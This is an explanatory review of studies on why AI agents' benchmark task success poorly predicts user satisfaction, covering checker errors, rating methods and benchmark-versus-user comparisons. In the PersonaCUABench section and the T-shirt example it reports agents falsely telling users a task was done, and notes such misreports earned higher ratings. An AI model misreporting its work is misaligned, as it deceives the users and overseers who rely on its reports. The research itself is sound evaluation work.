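# Why task accuracy fails to predict user satisfaction with deployed AI agents

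## What task success and user satisfaction measure

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model talks with a person and operates software for them, for instance to look up a booking or issue a refund. Tests of such agents mostly measure task success, which is whether the agent achieved the specified result, judged against a fixed standard. Satisfaction is the person's own rating of the service they received, and it can differ from task success for the same conversation.

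Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move her to a later flight. The agent changes the booking to the right date at the right price, but she has to give her booking reference three times, and the agent charges a fee to her card without telling her why it applies. A program that inspects the airline's records would count this as a success, but the customer might give it two stars out of five.

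### How a checker decides success

A checker is the program or rubric that decides whether an agent succeeded at a task. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a widely used one for *τ-bench*, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In each task, a simulated user (a language model playing the customer) follows an instruction that the agent cannot see. The agent has a policy document and tools that read or change a database of orders or reservations. The researchers worded each instruction so that the policy and the customer's wishes together allow only one correct final state of the database.

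When the conversation ends, the checker computes a score r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1. The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of text that the task requires. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can only do one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if it changes the database only by returning the bottle and its messages include "54.04" and "41.64". It can ask questions in any order and word its replies freely, but the original experiments limited it to 30 actions per task.

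The check uses the database because an agent's own report is weak evidence. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists.

For the flight change above, a check of this kind would return 1. The database contains the new flight and the correct charge, and the missing explanation of the fee would lower the score only if the task listed it as required text. The three requests for the booking reference don't affect the score because the database doesn't record them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient, since an agent could pass after processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm it, which violates the shop's policy.

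Checkers also give plainly wrong results. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because in those tasks a correct response leaves the database unchanged. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the opposite error in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the answer key listed $1,628, which included cancelled trips, so the agent failed.

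Such faults are common enough to change the scores substantially. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a public leaderboard, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and its best accuracy is 58.8%. On the 26 tasks that remain in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, also from Princeton HAL, the best accuracy is 83.1%. Sierra, the company where the benchmark originated, has since released corrections. These errors also affect any comparison with satisfaction. If a customer is happy to hear the right total but the task is wrongly scored as a failure, the data will show a customer who was satisfied with a failed task.

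Outside a benchmark there is usually no answer key, so companies rely on a model judge, a language model that reads the conversation and scores it. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench and compared a model judge's verdicts with the benchmark's own database check. The judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of conversations. It was consistent, but its construct validity (the degree to which a measure captures what people take it to measure) was doubtful. In one case the agent cancelled a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed it. A company that takes its "success rate" from such a judge may be reporting something closer to how well its conversations read.

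### Who gives the rating, and what it covers

The simplest way to measure satisfaction is to ask users for a star rating at the end. Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues did this in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), which studied a cooking and do-it-yourself assistant on Amazon's Alexa. Over twelve months they gathered about 30,000 conversations, and users rated 16.7% of them on a scale of 1 to 5. The ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, which suggests that people with a middling experience mostly didn't leave one.

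Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can yield little feedback. In the coding assistant that *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examines, users pressed one on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. The people who press them are also unlikely to be typical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses thumbs data for Anthropic's assistant Claude and warns that these users selected themselves. About three quarters of that feedback was positive in late 2024, which doesn't mean that three quarters of all users were satisfied.

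Surveys avoid part of this problem because everyone in the study answers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which people took the place of the simulated user on τ-bench tasks and then rated task success and quality. The drawback is that participants carry out tasks someone else wrote and don't pay any of the fees themselves.

Many studies measure satisfaction by asking an outsider to read the transcript instead of asking the user. For *UXBench* (2026), people with more than three years' experience in call centres judged whether each response would satisfy the user. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, had crowdworkers read 40 conversations about film recommendations and score both task completion and their overall impression. The two scores had a correlation of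 0.79. (Correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one score rises as another rises, with 0 meaning no such tendency.) This is weaker evidence that success drives satisfaction than such a high correlation might suggest, because the same reader gave both scores from the same transcript. Nobody independently checked whether the task was completed, and the scores didn't come from the person who had wanted a film.

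Ferreira and colleagues tested how well outsiders can judge user satisfaction by having three annotators rate 100 conversations from their study, 20 at each star level, from the user's perspective. The annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with one another but only 0.24 with the users' own ratings. Agreement among annotators is therefore poor evidence that they have judged the user's satisfaction correctly. Some of the difference probably comes from things no transcript could show, such as how much of a hurry the user was in or what they had expected.

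Ratings from simulated users measure satisfaction even less directly. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), people scored the practical usefulness of conversations at 1.57 out of 2 on average, while two kinds of simulated user gave 1.82 and almost exactly 2. Simulated ratings may still be useful for comparing agents, but they are estimates of satisfaction and need checking against ratings from people.

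A rating can also differ in scope. Transaction satisfaction concerns one episode of service, while overall satisfaction concerns all of a customer's dealings with a provider so far. Jones and Suh (2000), in *Transaction‐specific satisfaction and overall satisfaction*, found that the two are distinguishable and that they interact. A single transaction affected whether customers intended to buy again if their overall satisfaction was low, but had little effect if it was high. The woman with the unexplained fee may give the chat two stars and keep flying with the airline. Nearly all the data on AI agents concerns single conversations, so it can't show whether customers like her stay.

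The timing of a rating also matters, since a customer who rates the chat as it closes may not yet know whether the booking went through. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that operate websites, therefore collects two ratings from the simulated user on tasks that change something on the site. The simulated user gives the first rating when the agent delivers its result and the second after seeing what changed.

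### One hundred conversations

Success and satisfaction can disagree in two ways. A conversation is "successful but dissatisfied" if the task succeeded but the user was unhappy, as with the flight change, and "satisfied but failed" if the task failed but the user gave a satisfied rating. In a hiring task described by Li and colleagues, the simulated user, an older person, wanted to confirm a fixed price before anything was sent. The agent stopped before sending the offer, so the checker recorded a failure, but the user rated it 5 out of 5. This user had good reason to be pleased, but the "satisfied but failed" label also covers users who simply haven't noticed that the refund never went through.

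An invented example shows why counting successes and satisfied users separately isn't enough. Out of 100 conversations, 80 succeed and 75 satisfy the user:

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Total | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 60 | 20 | 80 | 75% |
| Task failed | 15 | 5 | 20 | 75% |
| All conversations | 75 | 25 | 100 | 75% |

In the table, users are satisfied 75% of the time whether the task succeeds or fails, so knowing the result of a conversation doesn't help predict the rating. A manager who sees only 80% success and 75% satisfaction would probably miss this and conclude that customers like the agent because it works. The same two figures would also fit an agent that satisfied 75 of the 80 customers whose tasks succeeded and none of the other 20. Only the cells inside the table distinguish the two agents, and filling them in requires a success verdict and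 a rating for the same conversation.

The table also shows how easily a mismatch rate can mislead. Of the 75 satisfied conversations, 15 failed, which is 20%. This rate needs to be compared with the failure rate among all 100 conversations, which is also 20%. If satisfaction indicated success, failures would be less common among satisfied users than overall. The mismatch rate also needs a stated denominator, because the same 15 conversations are 20% of the satisfied ones and 75% of the failed ones.

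A common summary of this kind of relationship is the AUC, the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For a random success and a random failure from the table above, the chance that only the success satisfied its user is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. The chance that both users gave the same verdict is 0.625, which counts as half, or about 0.31. The AUC is therefore exactly 0.5, and the correlation is 0. For the agent that satisfied 75 customers whose tasks succeeded and no others, the AUC is about 0.97.

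Studies use different cutoffs to sort ratings into "satisfied" and "dissatisfied". *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) counts 5 or more on a seven-point scale as satisfied, whereas Ferreira and colleagues treated 3 out of 5 as positive when they compared annotators with users. A stricter cutoff moves conversations from satisfied to dissatisfied, which can change the size of either mismatch between task success and satisfaction without any change in what users felt.

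### Three claims in one phrase

Saying that task success "fails to predict" satisfaction can mean three things. It can mean that users whose tasks succeed with a given agent are no happier than users whose tasks fail. It can mean that agents with higher success rates don't earn higher average ratings. Or it can mean that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to how satisfied its actual customers will be.

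Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Take the agent from the table, call it A, and add two weaker ones, each with 100 conversations:

| Agent | Tasks that succeed | Satisfied after success | Satisfied after failure | Satisfied in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 of 80 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 75 |
| B | 60 | 33 of 60 (55%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 55 |
| C | 40 | 14 of 40 (35%) | 21 of 60 (35%) | 35 |

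The three agents rank in the same order on task success and user satisfaction, but within each agent, users are no more likely to be satisfied when the task succeeds. This could happen if the model that completes more tasks also writes more clearly and repeats fewer questions, and users respond to those things whether or not the task succeeds. In the pooled data from all 300 conversations, 59% of users are satisfied after success and 48% after failure, but the whole gap comes from differences between the agents. Someone who saw only the pooled figures might conclude that success itself pleases users.

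Users can also be much more likely to be satisfied when their task succeeds, even if the agent that completes more tasks doesn't satisfy more users. Suppose one agent completes 90 out of 100 tasks and satisfies 72 of those 90 users, plus 2 of the 10 whose tasks failed. Another completes only 60 out of 100, but satisfies 54 of those 60 users and 20 of the other 40. Success makes satisfaction much more likely with either agent, but each satisfies 74 users in total.

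Bodhwani and colleagues found a large difference between results for single conversations and results for whole agents, though they tested a model judge's score, not user satisfaction. The judge had access to the company's policy and the agent's tool calls. On single conversations, its scores separated successes from failures moderately well (AUC 0.73). Averaged for each of 25 agent configurations, the scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the agents' success rates. The correlation was high partly because averaging removes much of the noise in individual scores and the agents ranged from weak to strong. When two agents' success rates were less than ten percentage points apart, the judge scored the worse agent higher in 31% of pairs. The agent-level result therefore depends on which agents are compared, and it is least useful to a company choosing between two good ones.

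Benchmark scores can also differ from success in real use for reasons unrelated to how users feel. Benchmark customers are usually language models, which *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls unreliable proxies for human users. Benchmark requests are also unusually complete. When Li and colleagues kept 74 tasks fixed but had simulated users of different ages and backgrounds put the requests in their own words, average task completion across nine models fell from 0.689 to 0.441. If real customers have a similar effect, benchmark scores will overstate task success in real use.

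Some real conversations contain no task to check. In Ferreira and colleagues' Alexa data, only 56% of users ever selected a recipe or project, but the rest could still leave a star rating.

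## How closely satisfaction follows task success in AI agents

Researchers studied how satisfaction depends on task success long before language models could carry out tasks such as changing a booking. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T published *PARADISE*, a method for evaluating computer systems that hold spoken conversations. They began with an earlier comparison of two train timetable systems. One asked callers to confirm each detail before continuing, while the other included its guess about the details in its next question. The first system succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long, and it was unclear which difference mattered more.

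### The PARADISE equation

Walker and colleagues let users' ratings decide. They modelled performance as task success minus a weighted sum of costs, and chose the weights that best predict user satisfaction:

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

The first term, κ (kappa), measures task success. In the timetable task, the caller and the system have to exchange four facts: the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the train's departure time. The evaluator compares these facts with a key and computes κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the share of facts that match the key and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. A κ of 1 means every fact matched, and 0 means the system did no better than chance. In the paper's invented data, the more careful system gets 79.5% of facts right against a chance rate of 7.9%, so its κ is 0.78. The other system's κ is 0.56.

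Each cᵢ is a dialogue cost, something users would presumably like less of, such as the total number of utterances or the number of "repair" utterances, which people and systems use to clear up misunderstandings. N converts each quantity to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below its average, to put κ and utterance counts on the same scale. The weights α and wᵢ come from multiple linear regression on users' survey ratings. A large α would mean that satisfaction depends heavily on success even when the costs are equal.

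The paper works through an example with 16 invented users. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, and the total number of utterances drops out, partly because it correlates with the number of repairs at 0.91. With these weights, the less accurate system scores higher, 0.44 against −0.44, because its users spent far less time correcting it. These numbers illustrate the method and aren't evidence about real callers. Walker and colleagues also warned against assuming that weights from one system or task apply to another.

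*Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a later user study in which other researchers applied the method to real conversations, with 544 dialogues and 42 hours of speech. It also reports that one model classified satisfaction correctly only 34.4% of the time but task success 94.7% of the time. A satisfaction rating is harder to guess, though, because it has more possible values than a yes-or-no result.

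### The same regression in 2026

Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, applied the PARADISE regression to conversations with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They hired 49 programmers to assess whether a medical records system met 148 requirements drawn from HIPAA, the US law that protects health information. Copilot helped them decide whether the software met each requirement, why, and where the evidence was in the code. The programmers then rated how far they agreed with each part of Copilot's answer. Two experts had already worked out reference answers. After quality checks, 34 dialogues remained.

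| Part of the answer | Programmers' agreement (out of 4) | Match with the experts (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the software meets the requirement | 3.27 | 0.381 |
| Reasoning | 3.31 | 0.520 |
| Location in the code | 3.34 | 0.203 |

The first and last scores in the right-hand column are F1 scores, which combine precision (how much of what Copilot named was right) with recall (how much of the right answer it named). The score for reasoning measures how similar two texts are, so 0.520 doesn't mean 52% of the reasons were correct. The figure for code location must contain an error, because an F1 score can't be higher than both precision and recall, which are listed as 0.151 and 0.142. Still, all of these scores are low, so Copilot was wrong much of the time.

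One requirement was that the system have procedures for creating passwords. Copilot pointed to the code for resetting a password, which is a different function, and the programmer strongly agreed. In cases like this, people believed a wrong answer. A programmer who thinks an answer is correct has no reason to mark it down, so these cases don't show that people don't care whether an answer is right.

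The researchers measured satisfaction with a separate questionnaire and used regression to predict it from 21 candidate measures in 32 of the dialogues. They used backward elimination, fitting a model with every candidate, removing the one with the highest p-value, and repeating this until every remaining p-value was below .05. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the one observed if there were none.) Three measures remained. Satisfaction was lower when Copilot's responses were longer (weight −0.583) and when more turns consisted of supplying information (−0.485), and higher when Copilot took the initiative (0.422). Task success was the last measure removed, at p = .134.

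Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues conclude that whether the system was right did not predict satisfaction, but 32 dialogues are too few to support this. If the true correlation between success and satisfaction were 0.3, a study of this size would miss it about six times in ten. The p-value of .134 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.28 in size after allowing for the three surviving measures. Its 95% interval runs from just below zero to almost 0.6, so the data are consistent with either no relationship or a strong one.

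It's also unclear whether the "task success" variable measured correctness. The researchers describe it as κ from a confusion matrix (a table of right and wrong matches), as in the original method. But κ can't exceed 1, and their values run from 0.55 to 1.80. Their average of 0.95 is also hard to reconcile with Copilot's poor match with the experts. If the variable measured something else, its removal isn't evidence about whether users reward correct answers.

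The surviving measures need similar caution. The number of information-giving turns correlated at 0.98 with the total number of turns, so the regression can't show whether programmers disliked being given a lot of information or just long conversations.

### Readers who judge from the transcript

Bodhwani and colleagues had far more data. For *GAUGE*, they ran about 3,700 conversations between simulated customers and 25 agent configurations, built from 14 language models from six companies. The agents handled the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench. Language models gave most of the satisfaction scores, but three people also rated 150 conversations without knowing which agent had produced them or whether the task had succeeded.

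Counting an average rating of at least 5 out of 7 as satisfied, their results were:

| | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Total | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 17 | 47 | 64 | 27% |
| Task failed | 23 | 63 | 86 | 27% |
| All conversations | 40 | 110 | 150 | 27% |

Of the 40 conversations with satisfied raters, 23 (57.5%) had failed. The failure rate across all 150 conversations was 57.3%, so rater satisfaction did not help predict the outcome. The paper also reports a very small p-value for a comparison of the 57.5% with a ceiling of 20%, but almost any selection of conversations would exceed 20% in a sample where most tasks failed.

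Of the 40 satisfied conversations, 23 failed. With so few conversations, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 42% to 71%, so the true rate could be well below or well above the overall rate. The correlation between rating and success is more informative because it uses the whole rating scale and all 150 conversations. It was −0.147, with an interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.01, which makes a substantial positive relationship unlikely for these raters and conversations.

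However, the raters only read conversations in which a language model had played the customer. They were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics". They saw only the messages a customer would see and couldn't check the outcome. In one conversation, the customer wanted all of his pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple, small, V-neck shirt. The agent said it had changed both orders, and the raters gave it an average of 5.5 out of 7. But one order hadn't changed, and a real customer would find out when the wrong shirt arrived.

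The choice of conversations probably weakened the relationship further. The 150 appear to come from a separate set in which the researchers ran a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 12 configurations and deliberately impaired four of them. One impaired version had to stop after six steps and completed no tasks, yet human readers rated it 4.64 on average, compared with 3.24 for an unimpaired version that completed 68% of its tasks. The shortened conversations broke off while they still read well, but a user whose own chat ended halfway through a refund would probably have given a lower rating.

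Bodhwani and colleagues report the same pattern in "five rater populations" on the customer service tasks, but four of these are sets of scores from language models. One kind of model judge played an ordinary shopper and was given only the visible messages. Its scores were somewhat informative about task success. Across the 25 agents, 32.7% of the conversations it rated as satisfying had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. In a smaller retail test, the figures were 53% and 68%. Its scores also depended on the type of customer. Anxious and sceptical simulated customers had the same success rate, 38%, but the judge's average satisfaction scores for them differed by 1.2 points out of 7.

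Of the 31 maths tutoring conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 contained a wrong answer. In one, rated 10 out of 10, the tutor worked out that each of 11 players makes 30 passes, then confirmed a total of 165 instead of 330. Without the error rate for all 50 graded conversations, we can't tell whether wrong answers lowered ratings. The example suggests they might not, because someone who needs help with a problem is poorly placed to notice that the help is wrong.

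### Ratings from people in the conversation

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people played the customer on 165 τ-bench tasks, all with the same agent, then judged whether the task had succeeded and rated the conversation. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's checker marked as failures to be successful, compared with 67% of those it marked as successes. They considered the other 33% of the checker's successes unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of overall quality and efficiency were also nearly the same for both sets of conversations.

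This is better evidence than ratings from outside readers, because the participants had to answer the agent's questions and put up with its mistakes, though they still couldn't see the database. Some of the disagreement must also come from the checker, since the study used the original version of τ-bench, which has faulty tasks. A participant might also have accepted a reasonable solution that the answer key didn't allow.

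The result is consistent with satisfaction depending on whether users think the task succeeded. Siro and colleagues found that perceived completion and overall impression were highly correlated when the same reader scored both. If users often can't tell whether a task succeeded, their satisfaction can depend heavily on perceived success and hardly at all on whether the checker passed the task.

Programmers are in a better position to tell whether an agent has succeeded, because they can run the code it writes. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied about 15,000 people who used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for their own work. Using a method called PULSE, they asked users for a rating of one to five stars each time the agent finished a stretch of work. Users rated 1,747 of the more than 36,000 sessions, or about 5%, and the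 average rating was 4.07 stars. People who left ratings tended to send more messages than those who didn't, but the two groups' sessions were otherwise similar.

No checker judged these sessions, so the closest measure of success is whether the session included a "push", which sends code to a shared repository and is a rough sign that the work was worth keeping. Ratings had a correlation of 0.117 with pushes and 0.101 with commits, which save a version of the code. Chance is an unlikely explanation for either correlation in a sample of this size, but both are weak. The correlation with pushes accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in ratings.

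Hardly anything else predicted these ratings well either. The researchers' best model used 15 features, including the tone of the user's messages and signs that the agent had misunderstood, but its predictions correlated with the actual star ratings at only 0.29. The session record therefore leaves much of the variation in single-session ratings unexplained, which limits how strongly any measure of success could correlate with them. Chen and colleagues also read 20 low-rated sessions and found repeated concrete failures, such as failed tests and missing software packages. Users became frustrated after several attempts to recover from them. The sample is small and has no comparison group, but it suggests that people care about failures they can see.

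### Comparing whole agents

The relationship looks stronger when researchers average the scores for each agent. The average scores from GAUGE's policy-aware judge had a 0.94 correlation with agents' success rates. But the judge was instructed to put policy compliance first and task resolution second, ahead of efficiency and professionalism. Its scores were therefore close to a measure of success, so the correlation provides little evidence about satisfaction.

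The model that played an ordinary shopper is a better test, since it had no information about the task beyond the visible conversation. Bodhwani and colleagues publish its average score for every agent, and the rank correlation between those scores and the agents' success rates works out at about 0.84. A judge whose scores revealed little about individual conversations still put the agents in roughly the right order. Five of the 25 show where that order came from:

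| Agent | Tasks completed | Shopper model's average score (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 2.71 |
| Mistral Small | 28% | 3.99 |
| Qwen3 32B (higher-randomness setting) | 37% | 5.60 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (higher-randomness setting) | 75% | 5.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 5.97 |

Many of the weakest agents got low satisfaction scores and the strongest got high ones, which is enough to produce a high correlation. But scores differed little in the upper part of the scale, where Qwen3 32B completed half as many tasks as DeepSeek V3.2 and scored slightly higher. A company that chose by satisfaction alone would avoid the worst agents on this list but could easily pick one that fails most of its customers.

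When choosing between similar agents, the shopper model preferred the worse one about as often as the policy-aware judge did, in 30% of pairs compared with 31%. The researchers give an uncertainty range of 12% to 50% for the judge's 31%, because many pairs share the same underlying models. When the agents differed more, the judge was wrong less than 1% of the time and the shopper model about 10%.

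These scores still come from a model imitating a customer. Chen and colleagues provide evidence from actual users of OpenHands, which randomly assigned each new conversation to one of the models being compared. Users were about 6% more satisfied with Claude Sonnet 4 than with its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 8% less satisfied with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. By comparison, showing users the agent's plan raised satisfaction by about 3%.

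Those estimates combine real ratings with predicted ratings for sessions that users didn't rate. With real ratings alone, the preference for Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-5 remains statistically significant. The preference for Claude Sonnet 4 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet is no longer significant, with an interval from −4% to 12%, so that finding depends on the predicted ratings.

The reason users liked GPT-5 less is harder to determine. Rated sessions with GPT-5 had fewer user messages (13.5 on average, against 19.2), and a smaller share of the sessions included a push (45% against 61%). The researchers think users were giving up earlier. However, GPT-5 sessions also showed fewer signs of misunderstanding (18% against 28%) and unfinished work (35% against 46%). A language model detected these problems by reading users' messages, so it had fewer complaints to find when users wrote less.

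### Benchmark scores and users' preferences

A company choosing a model often has only benchmark scores to go on. Chen and colleagues therefore sorted user sessions into seven types of task and matched each with a benchmark for similar work. In the comparison below, a positive number means that GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4:

| Type of task | Difference in user ratings | Difference in benchmark score |
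|---|---|---|
| Fixing continuous integration (automated build and test runs) | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing issues in existing code | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Testing code | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Web research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

GPT-5 was ahead on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven task types. In three cases, users preferred the model that did worse on the benchmark. The largest reversal was in writing code from scratch, one of the agent's most common uses. This may help explain why GPT-5 did worse overall despite its large lead on continuous integration.

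The paper also reports a negative correlation between the two sets of results, as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, but the seven pairs of numbers in its own table give about +0.30. With only seven points, none of these values is distinguishable from zero, so the data don't support the claim that users prefer models with worse benchmark scores. Some of the individual differences could also be chance, because the researchers required only 35 ratings for each batch.

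The benchmarks were a better guide to the earlier upgrade, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 had higher ratings on all seven task types and higher scores on four of the seven benchmarks, and the correlation between the rating differences and the score differences was 0.66. The benchmarks may have been a worse guide to GPT-5's ratings partly because coding benchmarks mostly give an agent a complete task description and leave it to work alone. OpenHands users sent a median of 10 messages per session, so how well a model responded to corrections and changes of plan could have affected their ratings without affecting its benchmark score.

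### What holds at each level

For single conversations, the evidence supports only the claim that a checker's verdict poorly predicts ratings from people who judge a customer service agent by what it writes. This holds for both the GAUGE readers and the people who played customers on τ-bench. Outcomes may still matter to people who can see them, and the OpenHands data weakly suggest that they do. None of these studies combines an independent check of the task with a rating from a customer whose own money or booking was involved.

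Much more capable agents tend to receive higher satisfaction scores, at least when a language model supplies the scores. When agents are similar in ability, satisfaction is an unreliable way to identify the one that completes more tasks. The evidence from real users covers only three models, too few to establish a general relationship.

Benchmark scores are the least dependable guide to what users will prefer, but this finding has the thinnest evidence. It rests on one coding agent and two comparisons between models from 2025, and in one of those comparisons users did prefer the model with the higher benchmark scores. The ratings cover only transaction satisfaction.

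## Completed tasks that leave the user dissatisfied

An agent can pass the checker and still displease the user because of something in the conversation. In the flight example, the customer had to put more effort into repeating her booking reference than the change should have taken. She might also have asked for something the checker didn't test, such as seeing the fee before paying it.

### The same task in the user's own words

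*PersonaCUABench* tests what happens when different people ask for the same thing in their own way. Li and colleagues took 74 website tasks from two existing benchmarks. In 38 of them, the agent looks up information on live websites, and a model judge checks its answer against a list of requirements. In the other 36, the agent completes an action, such as ordering food or sending an email, on a copy of a real site, and a program checks the site's final state.

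The study used 44 personas, four for each of 11 subject areas: an expert, an older adult, a young adult and a practical person with a deadline. Each has a profile of 37 attributes, such as income, patience and eyesight. A language model received the profile and the original instruction, then asked for help as that person would. It could leave out details, describe them loosely or add conditions. The agent saw only the conversation and could ask up to five questions. Each of nine models attempted every task five times, once for each of four personas and once with the original wording, for 3,330 runs in all.

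Average completion (the share of requirements met) fell from 0.689 to 0.441, as mentioned earlier, and all nine models, strong or weak, lost between 28% and 45%. Completion was highest for experts' requests, at 0.504, and lowest for older adults' requests, at 0.402.

Some of this drop comes from a mismatch between the checker and the request, but most of it doesn't. In 1,230 runs, a persona's request scored lower than the original wording had with the same model and task. Li and colleagues gave each of these runs one main cause:

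| Main cause of the lost points | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent acted on what the user asked for but got some of it wrong | 59.9% |
| The user never mentioned the requirement | 17.1% |
| The agent stopped because the user asked it to | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped early for another reason | 9.7% |
| The agent ignored something the user asked for | 2.1% |

In about 28% of these runs, the checker was therefore testing for something the user hadn't asked for, or had asked the agent not to do yet. In one case, an older user left out three businesses named in the original instruction and asked only for a nearby gym. The agent found a different gym, which satisfied the user but failed every requirement.

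In the hiring task from the first section, the original instruction was to send a job offer, and the older user added the condition about confirming the price. An agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reviewed the job and the candidates, filled in an offer for $1,800, left it unsent and told the user so. The checker scored the run 0, though it would presumably have passed an agent that ignored the condition and sent the offer.

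The user's rating is not enough to tell whether the agent served this person well. The agent that received the 5 out of 5 reported earlier ran on MiniMax M3. The DeepSeek agent stopped at the same point but got only 2, because the simulated user still wanted the hire. The model playing the user had the original instruction, so it could rate the agent against either that instruction or the simulated user's requests in the conversation.

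### Satisfaction after success and after failure

In 646 runs, the agent fully completed the persona's request. Users gave 62.7% of these runs the top rating and 25.9% a rating of 3 or lower. With the original wording, 84.1% of complete successes got the top rating and 9.5% got 3 or lower. This is the clearest sign in the study that an agent can meet every listed requirement without fully satisfying the person who asked.

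Part of the gap may come from the raters. The model rated runs with the original wording without a profile, so it had no particular budget, eyesight or taste to consider. It also rated failed runs higher, at 3.46 on average, compared with 2.81 to 3.43 from the four persona groups. The two sets of successful runs also contain different mixes of tasks.

Users were often satisfied with failures too. Of the 800 action runs that failed with a persona, the simulated user believed 56% were done when the agent delivered its result, but only 27% after seeing what had changed on the site. Requested stops account for some of this drop, and the rest may reflect users discovering that an agent had misled them. The table below covers the action runs that scored lower than with the original wording. The later ratings cover only tasks that change something on a site.

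| | Runs | Rating at delivery | Believed done | Rating after seeing the site | Believed done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped at the user's request | 138 | 3.69 | 62% | 1.86 | 7% |
| Other failure, agent misreported the outcome | 75 | 3.47 | 55% | 2.63 | 33% |
| Other failure, agent reported accurately | 130 | 3.13 | 41% | 2.31 | 24% |

Ratings fell the most when the user had asked the agent to stop, even though these agents had done what the user wanted. The simulated user saw an unchanged site, compared it with the original instruction and gave the agent a lower rating. Li and colleagues therefore treat the rating at delivery as the measure of whether the agent served the user. Excluding the requested stops, the share of tasks believed done fell from 46% to 27%, a smaller drop than in the headline figures.

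More seriously, the other rows show that agents that misreported a failure got higher ratings at delivery (3.47) than agents that reported it accurately (3.13). In one run, an agent using Gemini 3.8 Flash couldn't get past the passenger form on a travel site but told the user that it had arranged the checkout. Agents gave such replies in 26% of the action runs that lost points, with rates from 6% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 39% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

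The satisfaction gap in favor of agents that misreported hardly changed once users saw the site, going from 0.34 points to 0.32, so belief in the false report doesn't fully explain it. These agents may have got further with the task before failing, or the false reply may have kept influencing the simulated user. The researchers didn't randomly assign agents to tell the truth or not, so the comparison can't show how much a false report raises satisfaction.

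All of these ratings come from a language model imitating a person, and two human annotators chose exactly the same rating only about 37% of the time. The results show that a fixed specification can differ from a user's request, but not how often this happens with real customers.

### Why more information about the user didn't help

If agents do worse because they know too little about the user, telling them more should help. Li and colleagues tried this in two ways with one model, GPT-6 Astra, keeping the opening requests the same.

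When the agent was shown the user's profile, completion fell slightly on information tasks, by 0.027, and the change on action tasks was too small to distinguish from zero. The agent gave older adults shorter answers, but these met fewer requirements, and the users were no happier. Experts got longer answers and rated them 0.34 points higher, even though completion didn't improve. For experts, at least, tailoring answers to the reader can apparently raise satisfaction without making the task more successful.

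In another test, the agent had to ask at least one question before acting. Completion on the personas' requests showed no clear change, going from 0.434 to 0.421. This is partly because, when the agent lost points, it had usually been told the requirement and then got it wrong, so asking again wouldn't fix the problem. Also, only 24% of the 609 questions the agents asked in the main experiment concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already said.

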